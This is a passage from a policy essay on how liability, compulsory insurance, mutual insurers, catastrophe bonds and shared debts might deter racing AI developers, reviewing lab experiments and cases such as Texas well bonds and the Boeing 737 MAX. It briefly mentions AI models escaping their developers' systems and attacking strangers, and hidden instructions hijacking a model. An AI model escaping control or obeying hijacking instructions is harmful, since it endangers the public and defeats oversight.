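The threat of near-miss damages does little to deter a leader who is sure that no accident will happen. Weil therefore also wants the law to require insurance, with coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer, who is probably more cautious than the leader, then has to agree to take on the risk. A developer that can't get a policy could still go ahead if its investors put up enough capital instead. Weil was still presenting near-miss damages and mandatory insurance together with strict liability in a talk announced by Harvard College (2026).

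Cristian Trout would close that exception. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, he argues that a rich developer would insure itself through a captive, an insurance company that it owns, and that this would do almost nothing about its optimism or its hurry. (Optimistic investors would have the same fault.) Trout contrasts two designs:

| | Design that Trout expects to fail | Design that he recommends |
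|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and the businesses that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide range, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes, such as attacks on infrastructure or biological weapons |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Who may insure | Almost anyone, including captives | Only financially strong insurers, and no captives |

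Insurance also weakens a developer's reasons for care, because someone else pays for the accident. Trout's argument depends on the insurer making up for this by inspecting the developer and setting conditions. He thinks insurers work much harder on a few large policies than on many small ones. They can learn about the risk of small policies from the claims that come in, but waiting for a catastrophe is too dangerous, so they have to study that risk beforehand.

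The price of insurance alone would hardly affect the race. On a $2 billion policy, an extra percentage point of risk should add about $20 million to the premium, against a gain of $20 billion from moving early. Even a $10 billion policy, which Weil told AXRP is about the largest that insurers now sell, would add only $100 million. (Trout puts the largest policy at about $20 billion, which would add $200 million.) Insurance could slow a racing developer only if the insurer set conditions or refused coverage. Insurers already refuse to cover some firms against hacking unless those firms use multi-factor authentication, and Trout imagines similar conditions for AI, such as protection against hidden instructions that hijack a model.

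#### When nobody will sell the policy

Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few would offer up to several hundred million dollars of cover, for a premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit. Ordinary cyber insurance usually costs 0.05 to 0.5 per cent. He thinks nobody would sell a policy much larger than $500 million, although he wants to require $2 billion of cover.

The insurance market is also moving in the wrong direction for these proposals. In January, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) described start-ups and specialist insurers entering the market as some established insurers began to exclude AI risks. By September, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) was proposing government measures to reverse the retreat. Allen wants insurance to speed up the adoption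 of AI, so politicians who support an AI insurance market may want the opposite of what Trout and Weil want from it.

If no insurer will sell the policy, the sceptics are largely right that compulsory insurance amounts to licensing. An insurer's refusal may even reveal less about a model's safety than a regulator's would. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the classic criteria for an insurable risk, which include losses that happen by chance, a probability that the insurer can assess and a limit on the maximum loss. An AI catastrophe fails at least the last two, however careful the developer has been. An insurer might therefore turn down a fairly safe model because it couldn't estimate the risk, whereas a licensing authority would at least have to consider whether the model was safe.

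Weil admits that the requirement is partly regulation. Trout calls halting AI development for lack of insurance "a pyrrhic victory" and would instead encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. If they didn't, the government would force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly. Nuclear power has insurers of both kinds.

This solves the supply problem but weakens the insurer's veto over developers. If the insurer has to cover every developer, it can influence them only through its prices and conditions. If it can turn developers away, it is in effect a licensing authority, and in a mutual the applicant's competitors would make the decision. They would understand the technology better than any regulator, but they might shut out a newcomer or be lenient with one another.

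In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose a mutual insurer that would enforce standards, review its members' accidents and pool safety research. They note that settlements drafted by lawyers usually take the place of an expert investigation into what went wrong. A mutual could carry out that investigation, and its members would have a financial reason to learn the cause, which is a better argument for a mutual than the price of its policies.

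#### Cover above the insurers' limit

Other proposals would increase the money available to pay for damage. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Alphabet has already used such bonds for earthquakes. Investors put up the money before any disaster, so payment doesn't depend on whether the developer survives.

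Stetler (2025) proposes three layers of coverage in *Reinsuring AI*: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance for the worst losses. Weil rejects the similar arrangement used for nuclear power as a model for AI because it caps what the company owes and leaves the public to cover the rest. That arrangement pays victims but gives the company no reason to prevent the largest disasters.

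The objection is weaker if the government charges a premium for its layer equal to the expected loss. The racing developer's extra percentage point of risk of a $1 trillion disaster would then add $10 billion to its premium. The developer would owe the same amount under Weil's near-miss damages, but only after a near miss. However, the government would have to estimate the risk with no accident to learn from, and a premium that was far too low would subsidize risky development.

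### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers should have to pay the rest, in proportion to how risky each of them is. The idea comes from the American funds through which insurance companies cover the debts of a failed competitor. Friedman expects developers to respond by watching each other, agreeing on safety practices and sharing tools for controlling AI systems.

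In the trillion-dollar disaster, victims could collect at most $30 billion from the $300 billion developer, leaving $970 billion unpaid. Splitting that between two rivals of the same size would bankrupt them too, but two rivals worth $3 trillion each could pay their $485 billion shares. Shared liability therefore adds a lot of money only if some of the developers are very rich.

In Friedman's simplest version, the other developers pay only after the one that caused the disaster has run out of money. That developer is no worse off than before and still hurries, so the pressure has to come from its rivals. If victims have a 30 per cent chance of winning, the extra percentage point of risk costs the two rich rivals about $1.5 billion each, or $2.9 billion together. That gives them a good reason to send in auditors, but it is much less than the $20 billion the developer gains by hurrying.

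In a race for a fixed prize, rivals already want to slow a developer down, because its gain is their loss, but they lack a lawful and credible way to do it. Friedman would add an explicit antitrust exemption for safety agreements, which may be the most useful part of the proposal. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that would stop together need to see quickly whether the others have stopped. Rivals liable for each other's debts would have a reason and a right to check whether the others had stopped.

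Friedman admits that shared liability could tempt a developer to take more risks if others paid part of its damages, and so prefers that a failed company spend all its own assets before rivals pay. But letting the company fail could also do harm, for instance if it was close to a safety breakthrough or if a more reckless company bought its technology. Friedman therefore also considers having rivals pay sooner, through loans that the company must repay. Under ordinary liability, victims already bear the losses from a developer's recklessness, and Friedman would rather put those losses on competitors, who can do something about it.

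A weaker point is that Friedman would measure riskiness by computing power, model size and revenue. A developer could cut its share by shrinking but not by being more careful, unless the formula also counted safety work. Friedman acknowledges that the arrangement also depends on courts finding developers liable.

### Protection from suits in return for oversight

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes limiting developers' liability instead of extending it. A government commission would license private bodies that set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did couldn't be sued in tort when a customer misused their model and hurt someone.

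The protection doesn't cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, and a developer remains liable if its model escapes from the developer's systems and attacks strangers. Lawmakers could also restrict the protection to harms below $500 million. Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network, whose providers aren't liable for crimes their customers commit. Ball argues that without the protection, courts could blame the developer for almost anything, because almost everything people do involves intelligence.

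The protection would change little for the racing developer if its own model escaped, because the developer would be as liable as before. For misuse, the protection would remove liability where liability adds most to the developer's losses. If a customer used a model to corrupt the records of some small firms, causing $100 million in harm, the developer would escape the $30 million that liability adds, which is six times what it would lose otherwise. The optional $500 million threshold wouldn't restore liability for an accident that small, but it could for the $20 billion cyberattack.

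Ball's bargain replaces the lost deterrence with the private body's standards, so its effect on care depends on how strict those standards are. Joining is voluntary, so they can't be much stricter than the developer will accept. A developer that expects misuse lawsuits to cost $50 million a year, including legal fees, will accept up to about $50 million a year in extra safety work. Catastrophes add little to that figure. In the trillion-dollar disaster, liability adds $9 billion, so at a yearly chance of one in a thousand, protection from it is worth only $9 million. Stronger liability would make the protection more valuable and let the private bodies demand more, so Weil's proposals might make Ball's work better.

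Developers might also choose the most lenient private body. To discourage this, Ball would let the government revoke a negligent body's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. Each developer would therefore have a reason to avoid lax bodies and to care about the safety of the others certified by its own, much as Friedman intends with shared debts.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that when developers hire private verifiers, nobody who judges safety loses money by getting it wrong. It argues for compulsory insurance instead, pointing to car insurers, who fund crash-safety ratings and want them to be accurate because they pay the claims. But Trout warns that insurers competing for a new market may charge too little at first, to win customers and collect data. An insurer can afford that mistake on a $100 million policy,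 so the car comparison supports large AI policies much better than small ones.

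## Laboratory experiments on liability and racing

All of these proposals assume that developers take more care when they stand to lose more. Researchers can't run the same race between AI companies with and without liability, but they can pay volunteers to play a simplified one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, comes closest to testing the sceptics' claim, because it varied what players could lose while keeping the race the same.

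### A race with different losses

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 of them finished. Participants played in pairs, each running an imaginary company. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned players more points immediately. A player who chose it against a safe rival earned 2.4 points, and the rival earned 0.6. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2.

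The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only the winner then risked a setback, which would wipe out all their earnings from the race. In one version, the risk was 60 per cent for a winner who had always chosen the unsafe option and 30 per cent for one who had chosen it half the time. For other pairs, the maximum risk was 10 or 90 per cent.

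The table gives the average earnings, in points, of a player who makes the same choice in every round. The last column shows how often the real players chose the unsafe option after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Safe against a safe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | 64% |
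| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 56% |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, a player does better by being unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60 or 90 per cent, each player does better by matching the other's choice, so both could gain by being safe together, but neither wants to be safe alone. Firms that would stop only together in Fudenberg and Koh's model face the same problem.

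Raising the maximum risk from 10 to 60 per cent cut unsafe choices by about 8 percentage points, roughly a third of a standard deviation. Raising it from 60 to 90 per cent made no difference. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that the 60 and 90 per cent versions would differ, and added the 10 per cent version later.

Even the 8-point drop is uncertain. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the players in the 10 per cent version and 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version, so the two groups differed in more than the risk they faced. The drop is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex, attitude to risk and partners' influence on each other.

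The rules may explain why a much heavier loss changed so little. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent, the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A single unsafe choice puts a player half a step ahead, which wins the whole prize at a 10 per cent risk of losing everything. That choice earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for playing safe in every round. Players could therefore win at little risk however large the maximum risk was.

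#### Rivals and positions

The rival's last choice predicted behaviour better than the size of the risk did. In the simpler analysis, a player who had a 50 per cent chance of choosing unsafe after the rival played safe had about a 70 per cent chance after the rival played unsafe. The analysis registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, gives a much smaller rise, from 50 to about 57 per cent for a player who had just played safe. That estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

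The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, being a step ahead lowered a 50 per cent chance of choosing unsafe to about 43 per cent. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. When the player had just chosen unsafe and the rival safe, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe choices.

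Players whose first choice was unsafe also made somewhat more unsafe choices later, though this estimate was borderline too. Players' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices. The findings about rivals, position and first moves come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after seeing their registered predictions fail. They warn that these findings are associations, since each choice depends on everything that has already happened in the race.

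The experiment gives the sceptics some support. Making the possible loss six times larger, which is about what liability does to a developer whose AI agent corrupts the records of some small firms, moved choices by at most 8 points. But players in this game could only be safer by going slower. A developer that can buy more safety without losing time might respond much more strongly.

The game also did not test liability. A setback hurt only the winner, so there was no victim to compensate, and the researchers list liability only among the features future experiments should add. Because losers ran no risk, a player could protect themselves by staying half a step behind an unsafe rival. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, this earned about 17 points, compared with 7 for matching the rival's unsafe choices throughout. A real developer that held back could still be harmed by a disaster its competitor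 caused.

### Whether the threat of paying makes people careful

Other experiments test liability, but without a race. Cardi, Penfield and Yoon (2012), in *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?*, gave more than 700 first-year law students descriptions of risky behaviour, such as lending a boat to house guests without giving them life jackets, and asked how likely they would be to do the same. Some students read that there would be no legal consequences, some that they might face a large criminal fine, and some that they might be sued and have to pay for any injury. A fourth group read nothing about the law.

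The threat of a fine made students noticeably less willing to take the risks, but the threat of a lawsuit made little or no difference. This is limited evidence against relying on liability, because the students only said what they would do and had no money at stake.

John Goldberg, one of the two law professors who answered Polinsky and Shavell on product liability, raised a more specific objection in a review for the online journal Jotwell. Students in the lawsuit group read that there were "no laws or rules against" the behaviour. Goldberg thinks they may have taken this to mean that the law permitted it as long as they paid for any harm, which could even encourage the behaviour. Actual negligence law forbids careless behaviour. The objection is a good one, but it matters less for strict liability, which makes even careful people pay for harm they cause.

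Liability seems to make people more careful when they have real money at stake. In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013) ran a laboratory experiment with 192 students in Jena, Germany. The students did sums to earn their starting money, and the 30 best in each session of 32 went on to the main task. Each was then paired with another student they might harm.

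Every round carried a 5 per cent chance of an accident that would take all of the other student's money. A player could spend 1 of their 40 tokens, worth about 17 euro cents, on a precaution that cut that chance to 1 per cent. Some players never had to pay for an accident, some always did, and some had to pay only if they hadn't bought the precaution in that round.

| Rule | Share of rounds with the precaution | Prediction for selfish players |
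|---|---|---|
| No liability | 50% | 0% |
| Strict liability | 66% | 100% |
| Negligence | 70% | 100% |

Both liability rules raised the share significantly, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Going by these averages, liability reduced the chance of an accident from about 3 per cent a round to between 2.2 and 2.4 per cent. If every player had acted selfishly and calculated correctly, it would have fallen from 5 to 1 per cent. Liability therefore increased care much less than economic theory predicts, mainly because many people were careful without it.

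The tiny gain from buying the precaution may also have weakened the effect. Under strict liability with the smaller of two possible harms, spending 1 token on the precaution saved a player 1.2 tokens on average, a profit of about 3 euro cents. Some players may not have thought this worth calculating, but a company deciding on a $10 million safety programme probably would.

Without liability, students who described themselves as more selfish bought the precaution less often. Under liability, selfishness made no clear difference. If companies in a race behave more like the selfish students than the generous ones, liability might increase their care by more than the average of 16 to 20 points. This is a guess about companies based on a questionnaire given to students.

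### Liability as a message

A liability rule may also affect behaviour because people take it as a sign that causing harm is wrong. In *Laws and Norms*, Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019) separated this effect from the fear of paying. Players in groups of four chose between a harmless action worth 6 tokens and a harmful one worth 14, 16, 20 or 22. The harmful action cost the other three players 12 tokens in total, so the group gained from it only when it was worth 20 or 22.

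In some sessions, the researchers enforced the rules only half the time. Under strict liability, a player who caused harm then expected to pay 6 tokens in damages, so even the 14-token action was worth 8 tokens on average, more than the harmless one. Expected damages alone would not deter a selfish player. Yet both strict liability and negligence produced better results for the group than no law.

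Strict liability stopped more wasteful harm than negligence did when the researchers enforced it half the time. It also put some players off harmful actions that would have benefited the group, which supports the worry that strict liability would discourage valuable AI work. Deffains and colleagues estimate that players gave more weight to the group's welfare under either rule than without a law. They also describe earlier work by Theodore Eisenberg and Christoph Engel, who found that negligence rules changed behaviour through a sense of what was right and fear of blame, as well as through damages.

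Angelova and colleagues found weak evidence of the opposite. In the second half of their experiment, players who never had to pay took more care when the other student had more to lose, but liable players did not, perhaps because they thought mainly about what they would have to pay. This is one comparison among several, so it is still unclear whether liability strengthens or weakens people's concern for their victims. The answer might matter less for companies, because the people who decide on a release rarely meet anyone it could hurt.

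### Players who cannot pay or who share the bill

Angelova and colleagues also tested what happens when a player can't pay for all the harm. The other student lost either 30 tokens, which the player could always repay, or 50, which they could not. Under strict liability, players bought the precaution in 68 per cent of rounds for the smaller harm and 64 per cent for the larger one. Under negligence, they bought it in 69 and 72 per cent of rounds. None of these differences was statistically significant.

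This is weak evidence that the judgment-proof problem is harmless. A player who caused the larger loss could still pay at least 35 of the 50 tokens, and economic theory predicts that such a player will take care. Precaution stops being worthwhile only when a player has fewer than 25 tokens under strict liability, or fewer than 20 under negligence. Players in the experiment never had that little, but a developer would, relative to the loss, in the hypothetical trillion-dollar disaster.

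*Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, by Jacob, Lambert and Garcia, did find that inability to pay reduces care. In the experiment, two firms jointly caused harm and could each invest to reduce it. Firms that couldn't cover their share of the damages invested too little, and the better rule for dividing the damages depended on how much each firm could pay. This fits the standard theory, and the design resembles an AI accident in which the developer and its customer are both partly at fault.

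Liability can also backfire when people share it. In *Incentivized Torts*, Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard (2021) ran experiments with real payments and more than 200 people. They found that players could be just as likely to cause harm under group liability as under no liability. Group liability could even encourage players to cause harm alongside as many others as possible, probably because more people then shared the cost.

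This is a reason for caution about rules that split the cost of an AI accident among everyone who contributed to it. It applies less directly to Friedman's proposal to make rivals pay a failed developer's debts, since those rivals may not have caused any of the harm.

### Liability among competing sellers

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) combined liability with competition in an experiment with 936 students, reported in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. The setting resembled a garage whose customers can't tell which repair their car needs. Sellers could provide a cheap repair to someone who needed the expensive one, and still charge for the expensive one.

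In some sessions, the rules required sellers to provide an adequate repair, which the researchers call liability. Without competition or reputations, liability raised the share of possible deals that went ahead from around 50 per cent to more than 80 per cent, and the share of possible gains that the market captured from less than 20 per cent to more than 80 per cent. Letting customers recognise sellers who had cheated them before had little effect. Competition between sellers lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability many sellers still provided bad repairs.

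This result is some evidence against the view that reputation and competition will keep AI developers careful. But customers in the experiment knew only how a seller had treated them, while a serious AI accident would be widely reported. Liability in the experiment also made bad repairs impossible, whereas a developer facing a lawsuit can still release a dangerous model and risk having to pay damages. The result is therefore better evidence for a perfectly enforced safety standard than for damages.

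The people harmed in that experiment were also the customers, whereas in the laboratory market in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, sellers chose between a product that harmed an outsider and a harmless one that cost more to make. Competition did not eliminate concern for the outsiders, and some buyers and sellers avoided the harmful product even without liability. The students in Jena who voluntarily paid for precautions behaved similarly.

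### From students to companies

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of one change because researchers can hold everything else constant. The players in Jena knew the exact chance of an accident, what a precaution cost and what they would have to pay, whereas a frontier developer knows none of these precisely.

Liability also takes effect more slowly outside the laboratory. The Jena students found out within an hour whether they owed anything, and they could not appeal, settle quietly or blame someone else. A company can do all three, and the manager who approved the release may have left before the case ends. An experiment that delayed payment by a week would not reproduce this, because the player who made the decision would still pay.

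Companies also have lawyers, accountants and insurers who work out risks that a student might ignore. These advisers could make companies respond more to damages than laboratory players do, especially when the sums are large, but they could also make companies better at avoiding liability. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger, because they gave players no way to hide evidence.

A useful next experiment would repeat the race with a bystander who loses money when the winner has a setback. Some winners would have to compensate the bystander and others would not, and some would have too little money to pay in full. Comparing how often these groups make unsafe choices would directly estimate how much liability adds to deterrence under race pressure, at least for people playing for a few pounds.

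## What happened in other hazardous industries

Unlike students in laboratory experiments, companies can go bankrupt, move a risky business into a subsidiary or sell it to a buyer with no assets to lose. In a few industries, a change in the law altered how much of the harm some companies would have to pay for, while similar companies elsewhere stayed under the old rules. Economists treat these changes as natural experiments, which come closest to measuring how much deterrence liability adds among real businesses. However, none of them took place during a race like the one between AI developers.

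### Companies that could leave the bill to others

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner has to plug it because an unplugged well may pollute groundwater and leak methane. Plugging usually costs between $20,000 and $180,000 a well, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Around 2000, many Texas producers could not have paid that. The smallest fifth took in less than $27,000 a year each, and four-fifths took in less than about $1.05 million. A small producer could pump until the money ran out, close the company and leave the wells for the state to plug.

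*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied a 2001 Texas law that required every oil and gas producer to post a bond. A bond works much like an insurance policy, in that a private insurer promises to pay for environmental damage if the producer doesn't. Insurers base the premium on the producer's safety record and its ability to pay for damage (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019). Producers had to comply when they renewed their yearly licences, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so producers could not put off the date, and Boomhower could compare those that already had bonds with those that didn't yet need them.

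In that year, 14.9 per cent of producers left the business, up from 9.2 per cent the year before. The rate rose from 16.5 to 28.3 per cent among the smallest fifth and stayed at about 7 per cent among the largest fifth. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Producers that closed after the change abandoned about 0.025 unplugged wells per lease, compared with 0.08 for those that closed before it. Violations of water-protection rules fell by a little under a quarter, partly because small producers became more careful and partly because the worst of them had left the business. Blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas) per active drilling rig fell by 69 per cent.

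The blowout figure is the least certain of these. Boomhower could not match blowouts to individual producers in Texas records, so nobody can confirm that small producers account for the drop. Boomhower also measures the fall from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before anyone had to comply. Producers may have prepared early, but something else could have changed at the same time. In the online appendix, Boomhower checks the state's eight other rule changes from those two years, which were mostly procedural, and compares Texas with neighbouring Louisiana. Relative to Louisiana, blowouts in Texas fell by 51 per cent.

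The largest producers barely reacted, which fits the theory of the judgment-proof problem. They could already pay for the damage they caused, so the bond added almost nothing to what they stood to lose. Their weak response is therefore not evidence that liability fails to influence large companies.

Bonds also have to be big enough. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of 13 American states, the required bonds were smaller than the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. Producers can also avoid plugging costs by selling their wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, whose work NBER summarises, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. Five years after a sale, a well that had stopped producing was 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than one that had never changed hands, and the gap was largest for wells sold to small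 companies. Some sellers were probably passing old wells to firms with lower running costs, but others may have been getting rid of the plugging bill.

A Supreme Court ruling that weakened liability provides evidence from the opposite direction. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency can make companies pay to clean up toxic sites. Cleanup costs average $43 million for the most serious sites and can be far higher. Lyondell, Asarco and Chemtura each faced claims of more than $2 billion and filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of what it claimed. When a subsidiary couldn't pay, courts in some parts of the country let the agency collect from any parent company that had been able to control it. The Supreme Court ended this in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), ruling that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had directly run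 the polluting site.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared factories in regions where the ruling changed the law with those in regions where courts had already protected parent companies. Over the next five years, factories whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste on land than the others and made 15 to 17 per cent fewer changes to their production processes to cut pollution. Their output did not rise, so the extra waste resulted from less care. Most of the increase came from subsidiaries that were least able to pay or whose parents had financial troubles.

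All these factories remained liable for their own pollution. The ruling changed only who paid once a subsidiary had run out of money, so removing liability altogether might have had a much larger effect. In a summary for an Oxford University law blog, Akey and Appel (2019) acknowledge that they can't say whether the ruling did more harm than good overall, because protecting parent companies may encourage investment. They cite earlier research by Alberini and Austin, who found fewer environmental accidents under strict liability, and by Shapira and Zingales, who argue that companies can be well aware of their liability for pollution and cause the harm anyway.

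### Insurance that costs more for a riskier tank

A change in Michigan separates two effects that were mixed together in Texas, that of insurers judging each business and that of requiring it to have money available. From the late 1980s, American petrol stations had to show that they could pay up to $1 million for a leak from an underground tank. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds that provided this cover for a small fee, which was the same for a new fibreglass tank as for a rusting steel one. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 station owners there had to buy private insurance.

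Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. One large insurer charged $185 a year to cover a new double-walled tank and ten times as much for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An owner who replaced three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 a year in premiums.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that leaks then fell by over 20 per cent more in Michigan than in the neighbouring states. According to their article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Michigan's rate dropped from 6.51 leaks a year per 100 sites to 2.56, while Illinois's dropped from 5.23 to 2.82. About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout, and the rest from the closure of stations that had leaked most. Michigan did not lose more stations overall than its neighbours. Yin and colleagues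 estimate that the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up.

Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same proportion as Illinois's, it would have ended at about 3.5. The actual figure was 2.56, about 27 per cent lower. Owners may also have hidden leaks, since reporting one raised the premium by 10 to 20 per cent. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because failing to report a leak could cost $11,000 a day and buyers normally test the soil before buying a site, but they can't rule it out.

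Congress did not change injured neighbours' right to sue, so Michigan's experience is evidence about insurance, not about liability itself. It supports the hope that compulsory AI insurance can change behaviour before an accident, through the premium. But an insurer can learn most of what it needs to know about a tank from its age, material and number of walls, and no similarly short list of facts would let it estimate how likely an AI model is to escape from its developer.

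Direct rules had trouble with underground storage tanks too. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) finds that fines after a leak don't sufficiently deter small firms, which can declare bankruptcy, and that firms also ignore orders to manage the risk better. Rules need to come with inspections and with penalties that deter small firms.

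### What reputation does without the law

All three changes altered what companies owed or what they paid for insurance. None of them shows how careful companies would have been with only their reputations to protect, which is central to the sceptics' argument. Share prices offer a way to find out. When news breaks that a company has broken the law, its share price falls by roughly what investors expect the violation to cost. Subtracting the legal penalties leaves an estimate of the cost to its reputation.

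Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, studied American companies that had broken environmental laws. The companies lost market value, but the losses were about the same size as the legal penalties, which leaves little to attribute to reputation. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and the first report of an allegation cut a company's share value by 1.69 per cent on average. In one version of the analysis, lost reputation accounted for about a fifth of the fall, and even that could be due to chance.

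The same economists had found that when a company commits fraud, more than 90 per cent of its loss is reputational. Pollution differs because it mostly hurts neighbours who had no dealings with the company, while fraud hurts customers, investors and suppliers. The contrast supports Polinsky and Shavell's view that liability matters more when the victims are strangers.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, replicated the earlier findings and then tested newer data. Reputational losses were again too small to distinguish from zero. Average legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the value of the companies paying them. If that trend holds for technology companies worth trillions, legal penalties, the part of the deterrent that works, may be getting weaker.

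These results count against the claim that existing stakes are enough, at least for harms of ordinary size. In the 2005 study, fines and damages averaged $13.2 million, while the cost of cleaning up and complying averaged $93.6 million, yet share prices followed the fines and damages and not the clean-up costs. But the results cover only companies that got caught and whose cases reached a major newspaper, and they measure what investors expected to lose, not how careful managers were. The legal penalties also came largely from regulators, so the results show that the law matters without showing how much private lawsuits contribute.

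### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike most environmental violations, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes were widely known. Boeing faced a close rival, a licensing authority and the prospect of enormous lawsuits at the same time.

Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling A320 in 2010, and the next year American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus planes. Boeing responded by putting new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, because developing a new aircraft would have taken years longer. It told airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need expensive simulator training for the new version, and promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed that training.

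Boeing's 737 MAX included software that could push the plane's nose down. According to Fortune (2025), the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not told key staff at the Federal Aviation Administration about changes to this software before the agency certified the plane and decided what training pilots needed. The agency approved minimal, computer-based training. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty readings from a single sensor caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control. Boeing later admitted to conspiring to defraud the United States, according to the Department of Justice.

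Boeing had a great deal to lose from an accident with the 737 MAX. Regulators grounded the plane worldwide for 20 months, PBS reports, and by January 2020 Boeing put the cost at more than $18 billion. Yet Boeing did not tell the regulator everything, and it did not stop the plane from flying after the first crash, most likely because its managers thought a disaster was very improbable. Suppose that admitting the need for simulator training would have cost Boeing $200 million in discounts. Avoiding a possible $18 billion loss would justify that cost only if the managers believed that keeping quiet raised the chance of a disaster by more than about 1.1 percentage points.

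Liability would have lowered that threshold somewhat. The first jury to decide a case from the Ethiopian crash awarded $28 million in November 2025, or about $35.8 million with interest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Crash Victim’s Estate Awarded $28 Million by Chicago Jury* (2025). Another jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of a 24-year-old in May 2026 (Yamat, 2026). If all 346 families had won $28 million, Boeing would have owed another $9.7 billion, and the threshold would have fallen from 1.1 points to about 0.7. The true total is unknown because most families settled privately. The verdicts also came more than six years after the crash, so they can have influenced the plane's designers only as a distant possibility.

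Criminal law did not obviously do better. Boeing reached a settlement in 2021 that protected it from prosecution, and in 2024 the Justice Department decided that the company had broken it. According to Fortune, Judge Reed O'Connor wrote that a new deal in 2025 "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", but found that he could not block dismissal of the criminal case on that ground. In March 2026 an appeals court left the $1.1 billion settlement in place, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Bid to Revive Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

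The case offers evidence both for and against licensing. The agency approved a plane without knowing how its software worked because it relied on the company for the facts, and an AI regulator would be in the same position with a developer that knew its own models far better. But nearly all of the $18 billion came from the grounding, which only regulators could order. A company can lose far more money, far sooner, if regulators withdraw their approval than if it is sued.

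People remember the 737 MAX because two of them crashed. Commercial flying as a whole is very safe, and nobody can count the crashes that lawsuits, regulators and fear of losing customers have prevented. Boeing's case shows that liability, licensing and a large reputation can all fail to prevent crashes when a company faces a close rival, but not how often they fail or which of them prevents the most the rest of the time.

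### Nuclear power and a cap on liability

American nuclear power operates under strict licensing and capped liability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every reactor, keeps inspectors at the plants and can shut reactors down. The Price-Anderson Act governs liability for accidents. Congress passed it in 1957 because private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant and companies would not build without more coverage. The government promised another $500 million, and the Act capped the total that victims could collect at $560 million.

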